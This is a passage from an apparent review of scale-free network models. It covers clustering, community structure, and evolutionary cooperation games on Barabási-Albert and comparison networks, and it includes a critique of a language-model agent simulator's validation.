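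This is better evidence against a power law over the whole range of degrees than against a power-law tail. Leung fitted both distributions from one link upwards, and the fitted power laws had exponents between 1.43 and 1.94, so low that the mean would be infinite. This suggests that the many nodes with few links determined the fit. The comparison also left out Jackson and Rogers' own formula. For co-authors, r = 4.7 implies a tail with an exponent of 6.7, much steeper than the fitted power law but still heavier than an exponential at very high degrees.

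### Why the distribution doesn't identify the process

An estimate of r describes how people meet only if the model is right. The curve that Onnela and colleagues fitted to mobile calls, (k + 10.9)^(−8.4), has the same form as Jackson and Rogers' distribution. Its exponent implies r = 6.4, and its shift, which equals (r − 1)m when k counts all links, implies that m is about 2, fairly close to the 1.5 links per user in the data. This match doesn't show that people formed these ties by joining a growing network and meeting mostly strangers. In the phone data of Miritello and colleagues, people gained and lost ties at about the same rate, which doesn't happen in the model.

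Many other processes produce power laws. For example, a newcomer can copy the links of a randomly chosen node. *Scale-free networks with exponent one* (2016) lists others, including models in which nodes differ in fitness, nodes merge, or links form through optimization. A modeler can also set each person's number of contacts in advance and link people at random, which reproduces almost any degree distribution without growth or preferential attachment. Networks built in these different ways can have the same degrees but different numbers of triangles.

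Data on how degrees change over time are more informative, and Barabási and colleagues suggested using them to tell the processes apart. If a network grows to four times its size, preferential attachment doubles the degree of every existing node. Uniform attachment, with each new node bringing two links (m = 2), adds 2 × ln 4, or about 2.8 links, to each. In their simulation of a fixed population, degrees eventually grow in proportion to time.

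If degree means the number of active ties, the phone data match neither growing model, because that number stayed nearly constant. About 90% of users added new ties at a steady rate, as expected if people have a stable capacity for ties and regular turnover. But seven months may be too short to distinguish a steady rate from one that changes slowly.

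## What do scale-free models miss in clustering and communities?

A degree distribution shows how many contacts people have but not who those contacts are. For example, six people with two contacts each can form either two separate triangles or a single ring, and the degree distribution is the same. The clustering coefficient is 1 in the triangles, because any two contacts of the same person know each other, and 0 in the ring. Everyone in the ring can reach everyone else in at most three steps, whereas no path connects the two triangles.

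Large scale-free networks can differ just as much. In *Growing Scale-Free Networks with Small World Behavior*, Klemm and Eguíluz grew networks in which nodes eventually stop receiving links. According to *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, these networks have a mean degree of 2m and a degree distribution of 2m²/k³, the same as the mean-field formulas for BA networks. But in the most clustered version, the clustering coefficient settles at 5/6, while in a BA network it falls toward zero. The average number of steps between two nodes also grows in proportion to network size, but only very slowly in a BA network. Adding a few long-range links makes the paths almost as short as in a BA network and barely changes the clustering.

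### Keeping the degrees and shuffling the links

Researchers compare a network with the configuration model to see how much of its structure follows from its degrees. The configuration model is a network picked at random from all those in which every node has the same degree as in the original. One way to produce it is to repeatedly pick two links at random, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B, which leaves every node with the same number of contacts. If A–B belongs to one of the two triangles above and C–D to the other, a single swap produces the ring of six. Many random swaps preserve the degrees but randomize the rest of the network's structure.

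Newman and Park (2003), in *Why social networks are different from other types of networks*, give the clustering this model predicts. Suppose two contacts of the same person have i and j other contacts. The network has n⟨k⟩ link ends in total, so the chance that these two people are linked is about ij/(n⟨k⟩). A person at the end of a random link has (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩ other contacts on average, which gives

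C = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)² / (n⟨k⟩³).

In the earlier example networks with 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4, C is 0.0004 with the exponential tail and 0.0017 with the power-law tail. Hubs make clustering about four times as high, but even in the power-law network, fewer than one in 500 pairs of a person's contacts know each other.

Very heavy tails are an exception. When a power law's exponent is between 2 and 7/3, the predicted clustering increases with network size. Twitter's estimated exponents, 1.9 to 2.4, are mostly in or near this range, so its degrees alone could produce many triangles. The BA model's exponent is 3, which is too high for this effect.

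### Keeping the communities too

A stochastic block model sorts nodes into groups and makes the chance of a link depend only on the groups of the two nodes. This implies that members of a group have similar degrees. *Mixture Models and Networks* (2020) explains that, as a result, when a network has very uneven degrees, the fitted groups often separate well-connected nodes from poorly connected ones instead of identifying communities.

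Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, solved this with a degree-corrected version. The chance of a link between nodes i and j is

p_ij = θ_i θ_j ω_rs,

where θ is a node's own level of activity, r and s are the groups of i and j, and ω_rs measures how readily those two groups link. A hub has a high θ but can still have most of its contacts inside its own community. With only one group, the model becomes a version of the configuration model that fixes each node's degree on average instead of exactly.

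A rough calculation shows that communities can raise clustering substantially. Suppose the 10,000 people in the exponential network belong to 100 communities of 100 people each, and 80% of everyone's links stay inside their community. The chance that two of a person's contacts are both in that person's community is 0.8², or 64%. Two such contacts are 80 times as likely to be linked as in the configuration model, because 80% of each contact's links go to the 1% of the population in that community. Clustering therefore rises from 0.0004 to about 0.02. It stays near 0.02 if the network grows by adding communities of the same size.

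### How triangles disappear from a growing BA network

The BA model has no such communities. Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst, in *Mean-field theory for clustering coefficients in Barabási-Albert networks*, found that its clustering coefficient is approximately

C = (m − 1)/8 × (ln n)²/n.

With m = 1, the network has no triangles, because each new node brings only one link. With larger m, triangles form only when a new node happens to link to two nodes that are already linked. *The Clustering Coefficient of a Scale-Free Random Graph* (Eggemann and Noble, 2008) cites a proof by Béla Bollobás and Oliver Riordan that the expected number of triangles grows only as (ln n)³. The number of connected triples grows as n ln n, and dividing the first by the second gives the (ln n)²/n in the formula.

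The approximation is most accurate for large m. With m = 2 and 10,000 nodes, it gives about 0.001, while a longer formula that Fronczak and colleagues checked against simulations gives 0.004, which is still tiny.

Changing the tail of the degree distribution doesn't stop clustering from falling as the network grows. Eggemann and Noble showed that if every node gets a constant extra chance of attracting links, clustering in a network of n nodes falls even faster, as (ln n)/n. With uniform attachment, which produces an exponential tail, it falls as 1/n, according to *Nonlinear Barabási-Albert Network*. Modelers who want triangles have to change the growth rule in another way. *Growing Scale-Free Networks with Tunable Clustering* does this while keeping the power law.

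### Groups as the older explanation

Newman (2002), in *Assortative mixing in networks*, compared degree assortativity in ten real networks. Assortativity was positive in all five social networks, at 0.12 to 0.36, and negative in the five technological and biological ones, at −0.07 to −0.28. In a BA network, assortativity approaches zero as the network grows.

Newman and Park added that social networks have far more triangles than their degrees can explain:

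| Network | Clustering predicted from degrees | Measured clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Film actors | 0.0098 | 0.20 |
| Mathematicians | 0.00015 | 0.15 |
| Company directors | 0.0035 | 0.59 |
| Email users | 0.017 | 0.17 |

For a food web of 92 species, by contrast, the degrees predicted 0.47 and the measured value was 0.40.

They proposed that groups explain both differences. In their model, people belong to one or more groups and know each fellow member with probability p. This creates triangles because two people who each share a group with a third are often in the same group themselves. It also creates assortativity if the groups differ in size, because people in larger groups have more contacts, so members of the same group have similar numbers of contacts.

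If both the number of groups per person and the number of people per group follow Poisson distributions (the distribution of counts of independent random events), with means μ and ν, the assortativity is

r = p / (1 + μ + νμp).

For example, if the average person belongs to two groups, the average group has ten members, and p is 0.5, then r is 0.5/13, or about 0.04. If everyone belonged to exactly one group, r would equal p, or 0.5. Belonging to several groups weakens the correlation because a person's total degree depends less on the size of any one group.

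Newman and Park tested the model on two networks, using their real group sizes. Among 226 physicists who had written papers on networks, it predicted an assortativity of 0.145, close to the measured 0.174 (±0.045). Among 7,673 company directors, it predicted 0.116, about 40% of the measured 0.276. They suggested that part of the gap arises because directors on many boards tend to sit with others on many boards, which the model leaves out.

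The model's close match for the physicists is weaker evidence than it seems, because Newman and Park found the groups by running a community-detection algorithm on the same links whose assortativity they wanted to explain. For the company directors, whose boards were known independently, the model explained less than half of the assortativity.

A bigger problem is that all five social networks in Newman's comparison link people who shared a paper, a film or a board. A board of ten members produces 45 links and 120 triangles, even if some members hardly speak to each other. It also links each member to nine people who each have at least nine links themselves. High clustering and positive assortativity therefore come partly from how researchers built these networks. The email network doesn't have this problem, and its clustering was still ten times the predicted value.

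### Trends across 254 networks

In *Scaling laws in empirical networks*, Upasana Dutta, Alexander Ray and Aaron Clauset revisited these claims with a much larger collection of 254 networks, 88 of them social, ranging from about ten to ten million nodes. They left out networks that link people through shared membership, because such links create triangles automatically, and kept at most five networks from any set of nearly identical ones. They ignored the direction and strength of links.

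For each field, they fitted a trend line to whole-network clustering and another to mean degree. For social networks the lines are

C = 1.07 × n^(−0.3) and ⟨k⟩ = 4.2 × n^0.13.

At 1,000 nodes, these give a clustering coefficient of 0.13 and a mean degree of about 10. A BA network with the same mean degree has m = 5, and its clustering coefficient is (4/8) × 6.9²/1,000, or about 0.024. A typical social network of this size therefore has between five and six times the clustering of the BA network. The gap widens with size, even if m rises to match the growing mean degree:

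| Nodes | Mean degree, social trend | m of matching BA network | Clustering, social trend | Clustering, BA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.024 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 19 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.0013 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 13 | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 59 |

Many cooperation studies use m = 2, for which the same formula gives a clustering coefficient of 0.006 at 1,000 nodes. That is less than a twentieth of the value predicted by the trend for social networks.

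Individual networks are often far from these lines. Among social networks of the same size, mean degree varies by a factor of nearly 100, with large online platforms at the top. Dutta and colleagues also report substantial variation in clustering but give no single figure for it. The trend line for clustering is uncertain too. Changing the exponent by its standard error of 0.03 moves the clustering coefficient at 1,000 nodes from 0.13 to 0.11 or 0.17. A simulation can reasonably use 0.13 as a midpoint, but it is a poor prediction for any particular school or workplace.

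The lines also compare different networks of different sizes, so they don't show what happens to one network as it grows.

Including the excluded networks would have changed the result. The social trend gives a clustering coefficient of about 0.07 for a network of 7,673 people, but the company directors' network had a coefficient of 0.59. A modeler who treats board or co-author data as typical of social ties will include far too many triangles for a friendship or communication network.

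### Are social networks a special case?

Dutta and colleagues found that clustering falls at about the same rate in social and biological networks, and that social networks have about 1.5 times the clustering of biological ones of equal size. They describe this as a difference in degree rather than in kind. The 1.5 is a rough estimate because it is the ratio of two fitted multipliers, 1.07 for social networks and 0.7 for biological ones, and the second has a standard error of 0.5. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the older idea that clustering sets social networks apart.

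They also found that social networks are not more assortative than others. The fitted assortativity of social networks is about −0.07 at 1,000 nodes, compared with −0.08 for biological networks, and it reaches zero only at several million nodes. Every field included networks with positive assortativity and networks with negative assortativity. This contradicts Newman's pattern, but the two collections hardly overlap in the kinds of social tie they cover. Ties based on shared papers, films and boards produce positive assortativity, but friendship and communication ties don't do so reliably. For friendship and communication networks, the BA model's assortativity of about zero is not obviously wrong.

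To see what explains the trends, Dutta and colleagues generated 50 random versions of every network under each of three models and fitted new trend lines. Random graphs with as many links as the real networks had far too few triangles. For social networks, the configuration model reproduced the rate at which clustering falls with size, but the real networks had more clustering by a roughly constant factor. The degree-corrected block model nearly matched the real trend.

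The configuration model's success doesn't carry over to the BA model, because the configuration model used each network's real degrees. Between 1,000 and a million nodes, clustering falls by a factor of about 8 along the trend for social networks, but by a factor of 250 in a BA network with m fixed at 5. Larger social networks tend to have higher mean degrees, and the tails of real social networks' degree distributions are not all power laws with an exponent of 3.

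The block model's success is also less impressive because its communities come from the same network it is meant to reproduce, which gives it much more information than the configuration model. A match between trend lines also doesn't guarantee a match for each network. Still, the result is useful in practice, since modelers can copy the degrees and communities of a measured network and should get about the right number of triangles.

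### A simulator checked by its tail

Some researchers still treat a power-law tail as a sign that a simulation is realistic. In *POSIM*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) simulated three public controversies on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, using between 1,530 and 1,987 language-model agents based on real users. For a controversy about a restaurant chain's use of prepared food, they fitted a power law to the agents' interaction network and got an exponent of 1.87. This lies between 1.5 and 3, the range they described as "commonly reported for real social networks", and they concluded that the network had a typical scale-free structure.

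The fit is weak evidence even about the tail, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the power law with any other distribution. A pure power law with this exponent, starting at one contact, would also give the largest hub about 6,200 contacts, more than three times the number of agents in the simulation. If degree counts distinct contacts, the power law can't hold at the highest degrees.

The main problem, which a better fit wouldn't solve, is that a network with realistic friendship circles can have the same exponent as one with none. Randomly swapping the links of the simulated network would leave every degree, and therefore the exponent of 1.87, unchanged, but it would break up any communities and remove all the triangles except those that the degrees produce by chance.

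Communities matter for what this simulator is meant to study because the agents' emotions move toward the average of their neighbors' emotions. A network divided into communities could keep anger inside one group, while a well-mixed network would spread it. Zhang and colleagues found that emotions became concentrated in fewer categories, with a concentration index rising from 0.41 to 0.67, and described this as consistent with an echo chamber. But an echo chamber is a community whose members hear mostly from one another, and the index pools all the agents, so it would rise just as much if everyone became angry in a network without communities.

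Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated interaction networks with the real ones from Weibo, using a similarity score that ranged from 0.85 to 0.90 across the three controversies. They didn't specify which features the score covers, and they reported neither a clustering coefficient nor a measure of communities. For one of the controversies, a simple rule-based simulation without a language model scored slightly higher than POSIM, 0.87 against 0.85. Measuring clustering in the real and simulated networks, and comparing each network with shuffled versions of itself, would be more informative.

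## Why did cooperation spread on scale-free networks in the first simulations?

The high cooperation that Santos and Pacheco found on BA networks in 2005 came from the hubs, since these networks have few triangles and no communities that could explain it. A cooperating hub earns more when its contacts copy it, whereas a defecting hub whose contacts copy it runs out of cooperators to exploit. This mechanism requires unequal degrees and works better when hubs are linked to one another, but it doesn't require an exact power law.

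### The imitation rule

Santos and Pacheco used the simplified prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which P = S = 0 and b is the temptation. Researchers call it the weak prisoner's dilemma. The agents added up their payoffs and followed the imitation rule described earlier. *Coevolutionary games* gives the general form of the copying probability as

W = (contact's earnings − own earnings) / [(T − S) × larger of the two degrees].

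With S = 0, the first factor in the denominator is b. The denominator is the largest possible payoff gap between two agents with these degrees, so W never exceeds 1.

The rule slows copying between hubs and their contacts because the hub's degree is in the denominator of the copying probability. Suppose b = 1.5 and a defecting hub has 200 contacts, of whom 10 cooperate. The hub earns 15, but a contact earning 1 copies it with a probability of only 14/300, about 5%.

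Later studies kept this design, usually with a few thousand agents, a mean degree of 4 and cooperation assigned at random to half the agents. One of them, *Natural selection of cooperation and degree hierarchy in heterogeneous populations* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Poncela and colleagues, 2008), found that at least 90% of agents on BA networks cooperated permanently when b was below 1.7. Without a network, cooperation disappears at any b above 1.

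### Two linked hubs

Suppose b = 1.5 and two linked hubs have 20 contacts each. One hub cooperates, the other defects, and half of each hub's contacts cooperate. The cooperating hub earns 10 and the defecting hub earns 15, so defection looks better at first.

Most of the hubs' contacts have few links and low earnings, so they tend to copy the hubs. A defector linked to the cooperating hub and to one other defector earns 1.5. If it picks the hub for comparison, it copies the hub with a probability of (10 − 1.5)/(20 × 1.5), or 28%. A cooperator linked to the defecting hub and to one other cooperator earns 1, and copies that hub with a probability of 47%. The defecting hub therefore spreads its behavior faster at first. But it loses 1.5 for each contact it converts, while the cooperating hub gains 1. Once each hub has converted two contacts, both earn 12, the cooperating hub from 12 cooperating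 contacts and the defecting hub from 8 (8 × 1.5 = 12).

If the process continues until the cooperating hub has 18 cooperating contacts and the defecting hub has 4, the cooperating hub earns 18 and the defecting hub earns 6. When the defecting hub picks the cooperating hub, it copies it with a probability of (18 − 6)/(20 × 1.5) = 0.4. It picks this contact only once in 20 generations on average, so the switch takes about 50 generations. After switching, it earns 4 from its four cooperating contacts. A defector with two contacts can earn at most 3, so the new cooperator won't copy any of its poorly connected contacts, and they begin to copy it.

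When everyone has four contacts, cooperators can't make up for their lower payoff per contact by having more contacts. A cooperator whose contacts all cooperate earns 4, but a defector with three cooperating contacts earns 4.5.

The link between the hubs matters because a defecting hub can survive indefinitely without it. Gómez-Gardeñes, Poncela and colleagues proved this for a small model in which a cooperating hub and a defecting hub share contacts but aren't linked to each other. The cooperating hub also has cooperating contacts of its own. If the shared contacts aren't linked to one another and b = 1.5, the cooperating hub needs only two contacts of its own to keep cooperating forever. The defecting hub never changes either, because it always earns more than the cooperators it is linked to.

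The shared contacts switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. If both groups of contacts are large and equal in size, the model's equations imply that a share 1/√(1 + 2b) of the shared contacts cooperates in the long run. This share is half at b = 1.5 and a third at b = 4. In this model, cooperation survives even a very high temptation, but it can't spread to everyone.

### One cluster around the hubs

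In 2007 Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, looked for the same pattern in full networks of 4,000 agents. They let each simulation settle for at least 5,000 generations and then watched every agent for another 10,000. They sorted the agents into pure cooperators, who always cooperated during this period; pure defectors, who always defected; and fluctuating agents, who switched between the two.

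On BA networks, the pure cooperators always formed a single connected cluster that contained the hubs, but on random graphs they split into several clusters as b rose. A cluster is stable if no member earns less than any of its defecting contacts. At b = 1.5, for example, a member with 18 cooperating contacts is safe unless one of its defecting contacts has more than 12 cooperating contacts. A single cluster also has fewer members exposed to agents who sometimes defect, because small separate clusters have proportionally longer borders.

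The BA network's advantage depended on the temptation to defect, b. When b was only slightly above 1, random graphs had more pure cooperators, but BA networks had more at moderate values. As b rose further, pure cooperation collapsed on random graphs but declined gradually on BA networks. Clusters of pure cooperators disappeared from random graphs at b = 2, while BA networks still had one beyond that point.

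In a 2008 study, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that agents with more contacts remained pure cooperators at higher values of b. Between b = 1.7 and b = 2, agents with up to about 11 contacts began switching between cooperation and defection, and the share of pure cooperators fell to about 10%. Above b = 2, the number of contacts an agent needed to remain a pure cooperator grew exponentially with b, and at about b = 2.9 only the largest hubs were still pure cooperators.

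In a BA network of 4,000 nodes, the mean-field estimate of the largest degree is 126, while for an exponential network with the same mean degree it is about 19. If the degree a cooperator needs to hold out against defectors rose from 11 at b = 2 to 126 at b = 2.9, it would pass 19 at about b = 2.2. This is a rough estimate, because the threshold would be somewhat different on an exponential network. It suggests that the very large hubs matter most when b is above 2, where a defector gains more than twice what each player gets from mutual cooperation.

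### Narrow, intermediate and power-law networks

*Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) compared networks with narrow and power-law degree distributions. Each network had 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4. The narrow distribution had a Gaussian tail. The power-law networks were of two kinds, Barabási-Albert (BA) networks and BA networks whose links had been shuffled by random swaps.

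Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison included the snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector, and the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator. In all three games, cooperation was lowest when everyone played with everyone, higher on the narrow network, higher still on the shuffled scale-free network, and highest on the BA network. In the snowdrift game, for example, cooperators dominated the shuffled network at every level of temptation tested, and on the BA network they eliminated defectors.

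Santos and colleagues also tried broad-scale networks, whose power law is cut off at high degrees, as in the network of film actors. As they expected, the level of cooperation was between those on narrow and scale-free networks. But they report this only in a footnote and don't show the data, so it isn't clear which of the two levels it was closer to.

In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues made a more gradual comparison by mixing preferential and uniformly random linking to build networks of 2,000 agents, ranging from the BA network to the random graph. Cooperation fell smoothly as the degrees became more equal. If cooperation required a true power law with extreme hubs, it should have dropped sharply as soon as the networks departed from the BA network's exponent of 3.

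The mean-field method shows how much these intermediate networks can differ from a BA network. If a growing network of 2,000 nodes makes half its links preferentially and half at random, its exponent is 5 and its largest degree is about 36, compared with 89 for preferential attachment alone and 17 for uniform attachment alone. The method of Poncela and colleagues produces a random graph rather than an exponential network at its fully random extreme, but its intermediate networks also have exponents above 3.

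Neither comparison includes a plain exponential network. The closest substitute is the random graph, which has a thinner tail but the same variance in degree as the exponential example network with a mean degree of 4. The table compares the networks at 4,000 nodes. Its largest degrees and means of k squared are estimates for an infinite or mean-field version of each network, and its ranking combines the results of Poncela and colleagues' two studies.

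| Network, mean degree 4 | Largest degree | Mean of k squared | Cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular | 4 | 16 | Lowest |
| Random graph | about 13 | 20 | Clearly higher than regular |
| Exponential | about 19 | 20 | Not simulated in these studies |
| Shuffled BA | about 126 | about 33 | Survives higher temptation than on the random graph |
| BA | about 126 | about 33 | Highest |

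The step from the regular network to the random graph shows that even a little inequality in degree helps. Poncela and colleagues concluded that the small differences in degree on a random graph are enough for the feedback between hubs and their contacts to work. An exponential network should therefore also show some of the gain. The table doesn't show what share, because the size of each step depends on b.

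The two-hub example leads to a similar conclusion. Its hubs each have 20 contacts, about as many as the best-connected agent in the exponential network of 10,000. The copying probability depends only on the proportion of each hub's contacts who cooperate, so with the same proportions it would still be 0.4 for hubs with 10 or 200 contacts.

Hubs are more often linked to other hubs in a power-law network than in an exponential one. If links are random, an agent with 20 contacts in the power-law example network has on average nearly two contacts who also have at least 20, compared with about 0.01 in the exponential network. The difference is smaller for agents with at least 10 contacts, at about 1.9 against 0.5. A cooperating hub in an exponential network can convert its poorly connected contacts, but it seldom has a direct link to another hub of its size.

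Poncela and colleagues also found more cooperation in larger networks with the same mean degree, which they attributed to the larger maximum degree. Network size should therefore matter less when the degree distribution has an exponential tail, because the largest degree then rises much more slowly as the network grows.

### The same degrees with different links

Shuffling leaves every degree unchanged, so the power law can't explain the difference in cooperation between the BA network and its shuffled version. Poncela and colleagues studied this difference in 2009 with 4,000 agents and 1,000 simulations for each value of b. The shuffled networks had fewer pure cooperators than either BA networks or random graphs. Between b = 1.2 and b = 1.9, most agents switched between cooperating and defecting, and these agents supplied most of the cooperation. The pure cooperators sometimes formed several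 clusters instead of one, which left them more exposed to defectors.

The usual explanation is that shuffling removes links between hubs. In a BA network, the oldest nodes have the most contacts and tend to be linked to one another. This explanation is plausible given the two-hub example, but shuffling also adds links between nodes with few contacts. Every link in a BA network with m = 2 joins a new node to an older one that already had at least two links. Two nodes with only two contacts each are therefore never linked, except possibly in the small starting group. About half of all nodes have exactly two contacts, and after shuffling, about a quarter of their contacts also have exactly two. Some agents with few contacts then have no well-connected agent to copy. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the loss of links between hubs.

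In the same study, Poncela and colleagues showed more directly that degrees alone aren't enough. Their equations treat all agents of the same degree alike and assume that every agent has the same proportion l of cooperating contacts. A cooperator of degree k then earns kl, and a defector earns bkl. At b = 1.5, a defector with 12 contacts copies only cooperators with more than 18 contacts, while a cooperator with 12 contacts copies any defector with more than 8.

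When cooperators started out scattered at random, these equations predicted that cooperation would die out at any b above 1, for both a power law and the random graph's distribution. The simulations on shuffled networks contradicted this. The equations leave out the way a cooperating hub ends up with more cooperating contacts than a defecting hub, which decides the two-hub example. Cooperation did survive in the equations when all agents above a certain degree cooperated from the start. A power law can therefore protect cooperation that has already reached the hubs, but whether it reaches them depends partly on who is linked to whom.

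### When cooperating with a defector is costly

The weak prisoner's dilemma is an easy test for cooperation because a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. Santos and colleagues varied the cooperator's payoff in that meeting, S, as well as the temptation to defect. They found that temptation had little effect on cooperation in scale-free networks, but a negative S still reduced it strongly. Cooperators survived larger losses on BA networks than on shuffled ones, but only up to a limit.

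A donation game in which the benefit is three times the cost has T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 when the payoffs are scaled so that R = 1. In the two-hub example, the cooperating hub now earns 18 − 2 × 0.5 = 17, and the defecting hub still earns 6. The copying probability falls to 11/(20 × 2), or about 0.28. The new payoffs matter more after the defecting hub switches to cooperation. With 4 cooperating and 16 defecting contacts, it earns 4 − 16 × 0.5 = −4, while each defecting contact gets 1.5 from the hub alone. No contact has a reason to copy the hub, and the hub may soon copy one of them and return to defection.

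Cooperators on a BA network may therefore need a head start. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, simulated donation games among 1,000 agents with a mean degree of 4. At every level of cooperation, they measured how much more likely the number of cooperators was to rise than to fall, averaged over millions of runs. On networks where everyone had the same degree, the population moved toward a stable mix of cooperators and defectors. On BA networks, cooperators tended to decline if their number was below a threshold. Above it, they took over the hubs and then nearly the whole population.

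Two BA runs with a benefit five times the cost both started with 50% cooperators, but in one everyone eventually cooperated, and in the other everyone defected. An average cooperation level of 50% could therefore mean that everyone cooperated in half the runs and no one did in the other half, rather than that half the agents cooperated in a typical run.

In the 2007 study by Poncela and colleagues, by contrast, some cooperation survived on BA networks however few cooperators there were at the start. Cooperators in that study lost nothing by meeting defectors, and agents never copied a contact who was earning less. In the simulations of Pinheiro and colleagues, cooperators lost by meeting defectors and agents sometimes copied contacts who were earning less, both of which make it harder for a few isolated cooperators to survive until cooperation spreads to a hub.

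The low mean degree of 4 also helps cooperation. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found that on networks with a high mean degree, unequal degrees sustained cooperation only if agents could also change their contacts. When agents have many contacts, they come closer to playing with everyone, and clusters of cooperators are less isolated from defectors. A mean of 4 is low for a social network, since the trend described earlier gives about 10 even for a network of 1,000 nodes.

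Santos and colleagues' main results held for populations of about 100 to 100,000 agents, but at the lower end, chance differences between networks and between runs prevented a clear outcome. A single run with 50 or 80 agents, the sizes used in some language-model simulations, is therefore weak evidence about the network's effect.

### Public goods

Many real dilemmas involve groups rather than pairs. In a public goods game, cooperators contribute to a common pot, the total is multiplied by a factor r, and all group members share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. In 2008 Santos, Pacheco and a colleague put this game on networks, and the review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) describes the model. Each agent plays one game centered on itself and one centered on each of its contacts, so an agent with k contacts plays k + 1 games.

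Cooperators can contribute in two ways. Under a fixed cost per game, a cooperator contributes c to every game, so a hub with 20 contacts gives 21c in total and an agent with two contacts gives 3c. Under a fixed cost per individual, a cooperator divides a single contribution c equally among its games, so the hub gives c/21 to each and the agent with two contacts gives c/3.

Scale-free networks raised cooperation in both versions, but much more with a fixed cost per individual. A defector does better than a cooperator in the same game by not paying, and under this rule a hub saves only a seventh as much per game by defecting as an agent with two contacts does. Much of the gain therefore comes from an assumption about who pays how much, not just from the network. The assumption suits a person who gives a fixed sum to charity however many appeals arrive, but it fits poorly when each project takes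 its own time and effort.

Links between hubs appeared to be part of the reason BA networks did better than shuffled ones in the two-player game, but they don't always help in group games. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) reports that the benefit of a scale-free network can disappear when well-connected agents are linked mainly to one another, because this reduces the advantage of cooperating hubs. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) reports that this way of playing public goods games can also amplify inequality between agents, so a high level of cooperation doesn't mean that everyone benefits equally.

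Researchers still use much the same design. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) compares three networks with a mean degree of 4: a ring in which every node has the same degree, a small-world network with 5% of the ring's links rewired, and a scale-free network with m = 2. Nodes in each of the first two networks have almost equal degrees, so any advantage of the scale-free network could come from the power law, from unequal degrees in general, or from the arrangement of links. Adding a network grown by uniform attachment, which has unequal degrees but an exponential tail, and a shuffled version of the scale-free network would help separate these explanations.

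## Does the advantage survive other payoff and imitation rules?

BA networks lose most of their advantage if agents compare average payoff per contact instead of total payoff. Deducting a modest amount from an agent's payoff for each link has a similar effect, and under one imitation rule BA networks do worse than random graphs. Their high cooperation therefore depends on the rules of the simulation as much as on the hubs.

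### Totals and averages

In the two-hub example, the cooperating hub ended up with 18 cooperators among its 20 contacts and a total payoff of 18, which no poorly connected neighbor could match. But its average payoff is only 0.9 per contact. With a temptation of 1.5, a defector averages 1.5 if all its contacts cooperate, even if the hub is its only contact. If the copying probability is the difference in averages divided by the temptation, the hub copies such a neighbor with probability (1.5 − 0.9)/1.5 = 0.4 whenever it picks one for comparison, up from zero when totals were compared.

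The first challenge of this kind appeared in 2005, the same year as Santos and Pacheco's result. In *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, Wu, Xu and Wang simulated 10,000 agents on BA networks with a mean degree of 4. They tested three imitation rules based on average payoffs. Under the first, agents copied the neighbor with the highest average; under the second, they followed Santos and Pacheco's rule with averages in place of totals; under the third, they sometimes copied a neighbor who was doing worse. Cooperation was low at high temptation under all three rules, and under the third it died out above a threshold. The results were much the same on a random network where every agent had exactly four neighbors.

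Wu and colleagues concluded that the updating dynamics mattered more than the scale-free structure. Their control run suggests that the payoffs in particular mattered. When they went back to using total payoffs in Santos and Pacheco's rule, cooperation again dominated at every temptation value up to 2.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku filled in the range between the two extremes in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*. Their agents compared a mixture,

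payoff = α × total + (1 − α) × average,

where α runs from 0 to 1. With pure totals, cooperators dominated for all temptations between 1 and 2. As α fell, cooperation declined continuously, and with pure averages it practically disappeared above a temptation of 1.2, much as on regular networks. Tomassini and colleagues found the same steady decline with a different formula for the mixture.

Cooperators occupied most of the hubs until α was almost zero, and behavior kept spreading from well-connected agents to poorly connected ones. Even a small weight on totals puts a cooperating hub ahead of a defector with one contact. In the two-hub example, the hub's mixed payoff is 18α + 0.9(1 − α), which exceeds the defector's 1.5 once α is above about 0.035. But Szolnoki and colleagues also found that hubs changed their behavior far more often when α was low, so cooperators didn't hold a hub long enough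 for cooperation to spread widely around it.

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014) pointed out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* that averaging payoffs also changes the game. Suppose a hub has 20 contacts who know nobody else, and a cooperator gives up 1 to give the other player 3. After averaging, the hub loses only 1/20 for each benefit of 3 it provides. Each contact still loses the full 1 but raises the hub's average by only 3/20. Most agents in a scale-free network have few contacts, so most of them face a worse exchange than the game's stated payoffs imply. For a very large star-shaped network like this one, Maciejewski and colleagues derived that averaging eliminates the conditions for cooperation when payoffs affect imitation only slightly.

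Averaging payoffs also has an effect unrelated to hubs. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) notes that it can shrink the payoff differences between individuals, which weakens selection. If the chance of imitation depends on the raw payoff difference, this can confound a comparison between total and average payoffs. It can't explain the results of Wu and colleagues or Szolnoki and colleagues, because both groups rescaled the copying probability to match the range of possible payoffs.

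### A cost for every link

Averaging payoffs over contacts removes the benefit of having many contacts, while a charge per link can make having many a disadvantage. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda used total payoffs but charged each player h for every contact in every round. A cooperator with k contacts, a share x of whom cooperate, then earns k(x − h). If x is less than h, the loss grows with k.

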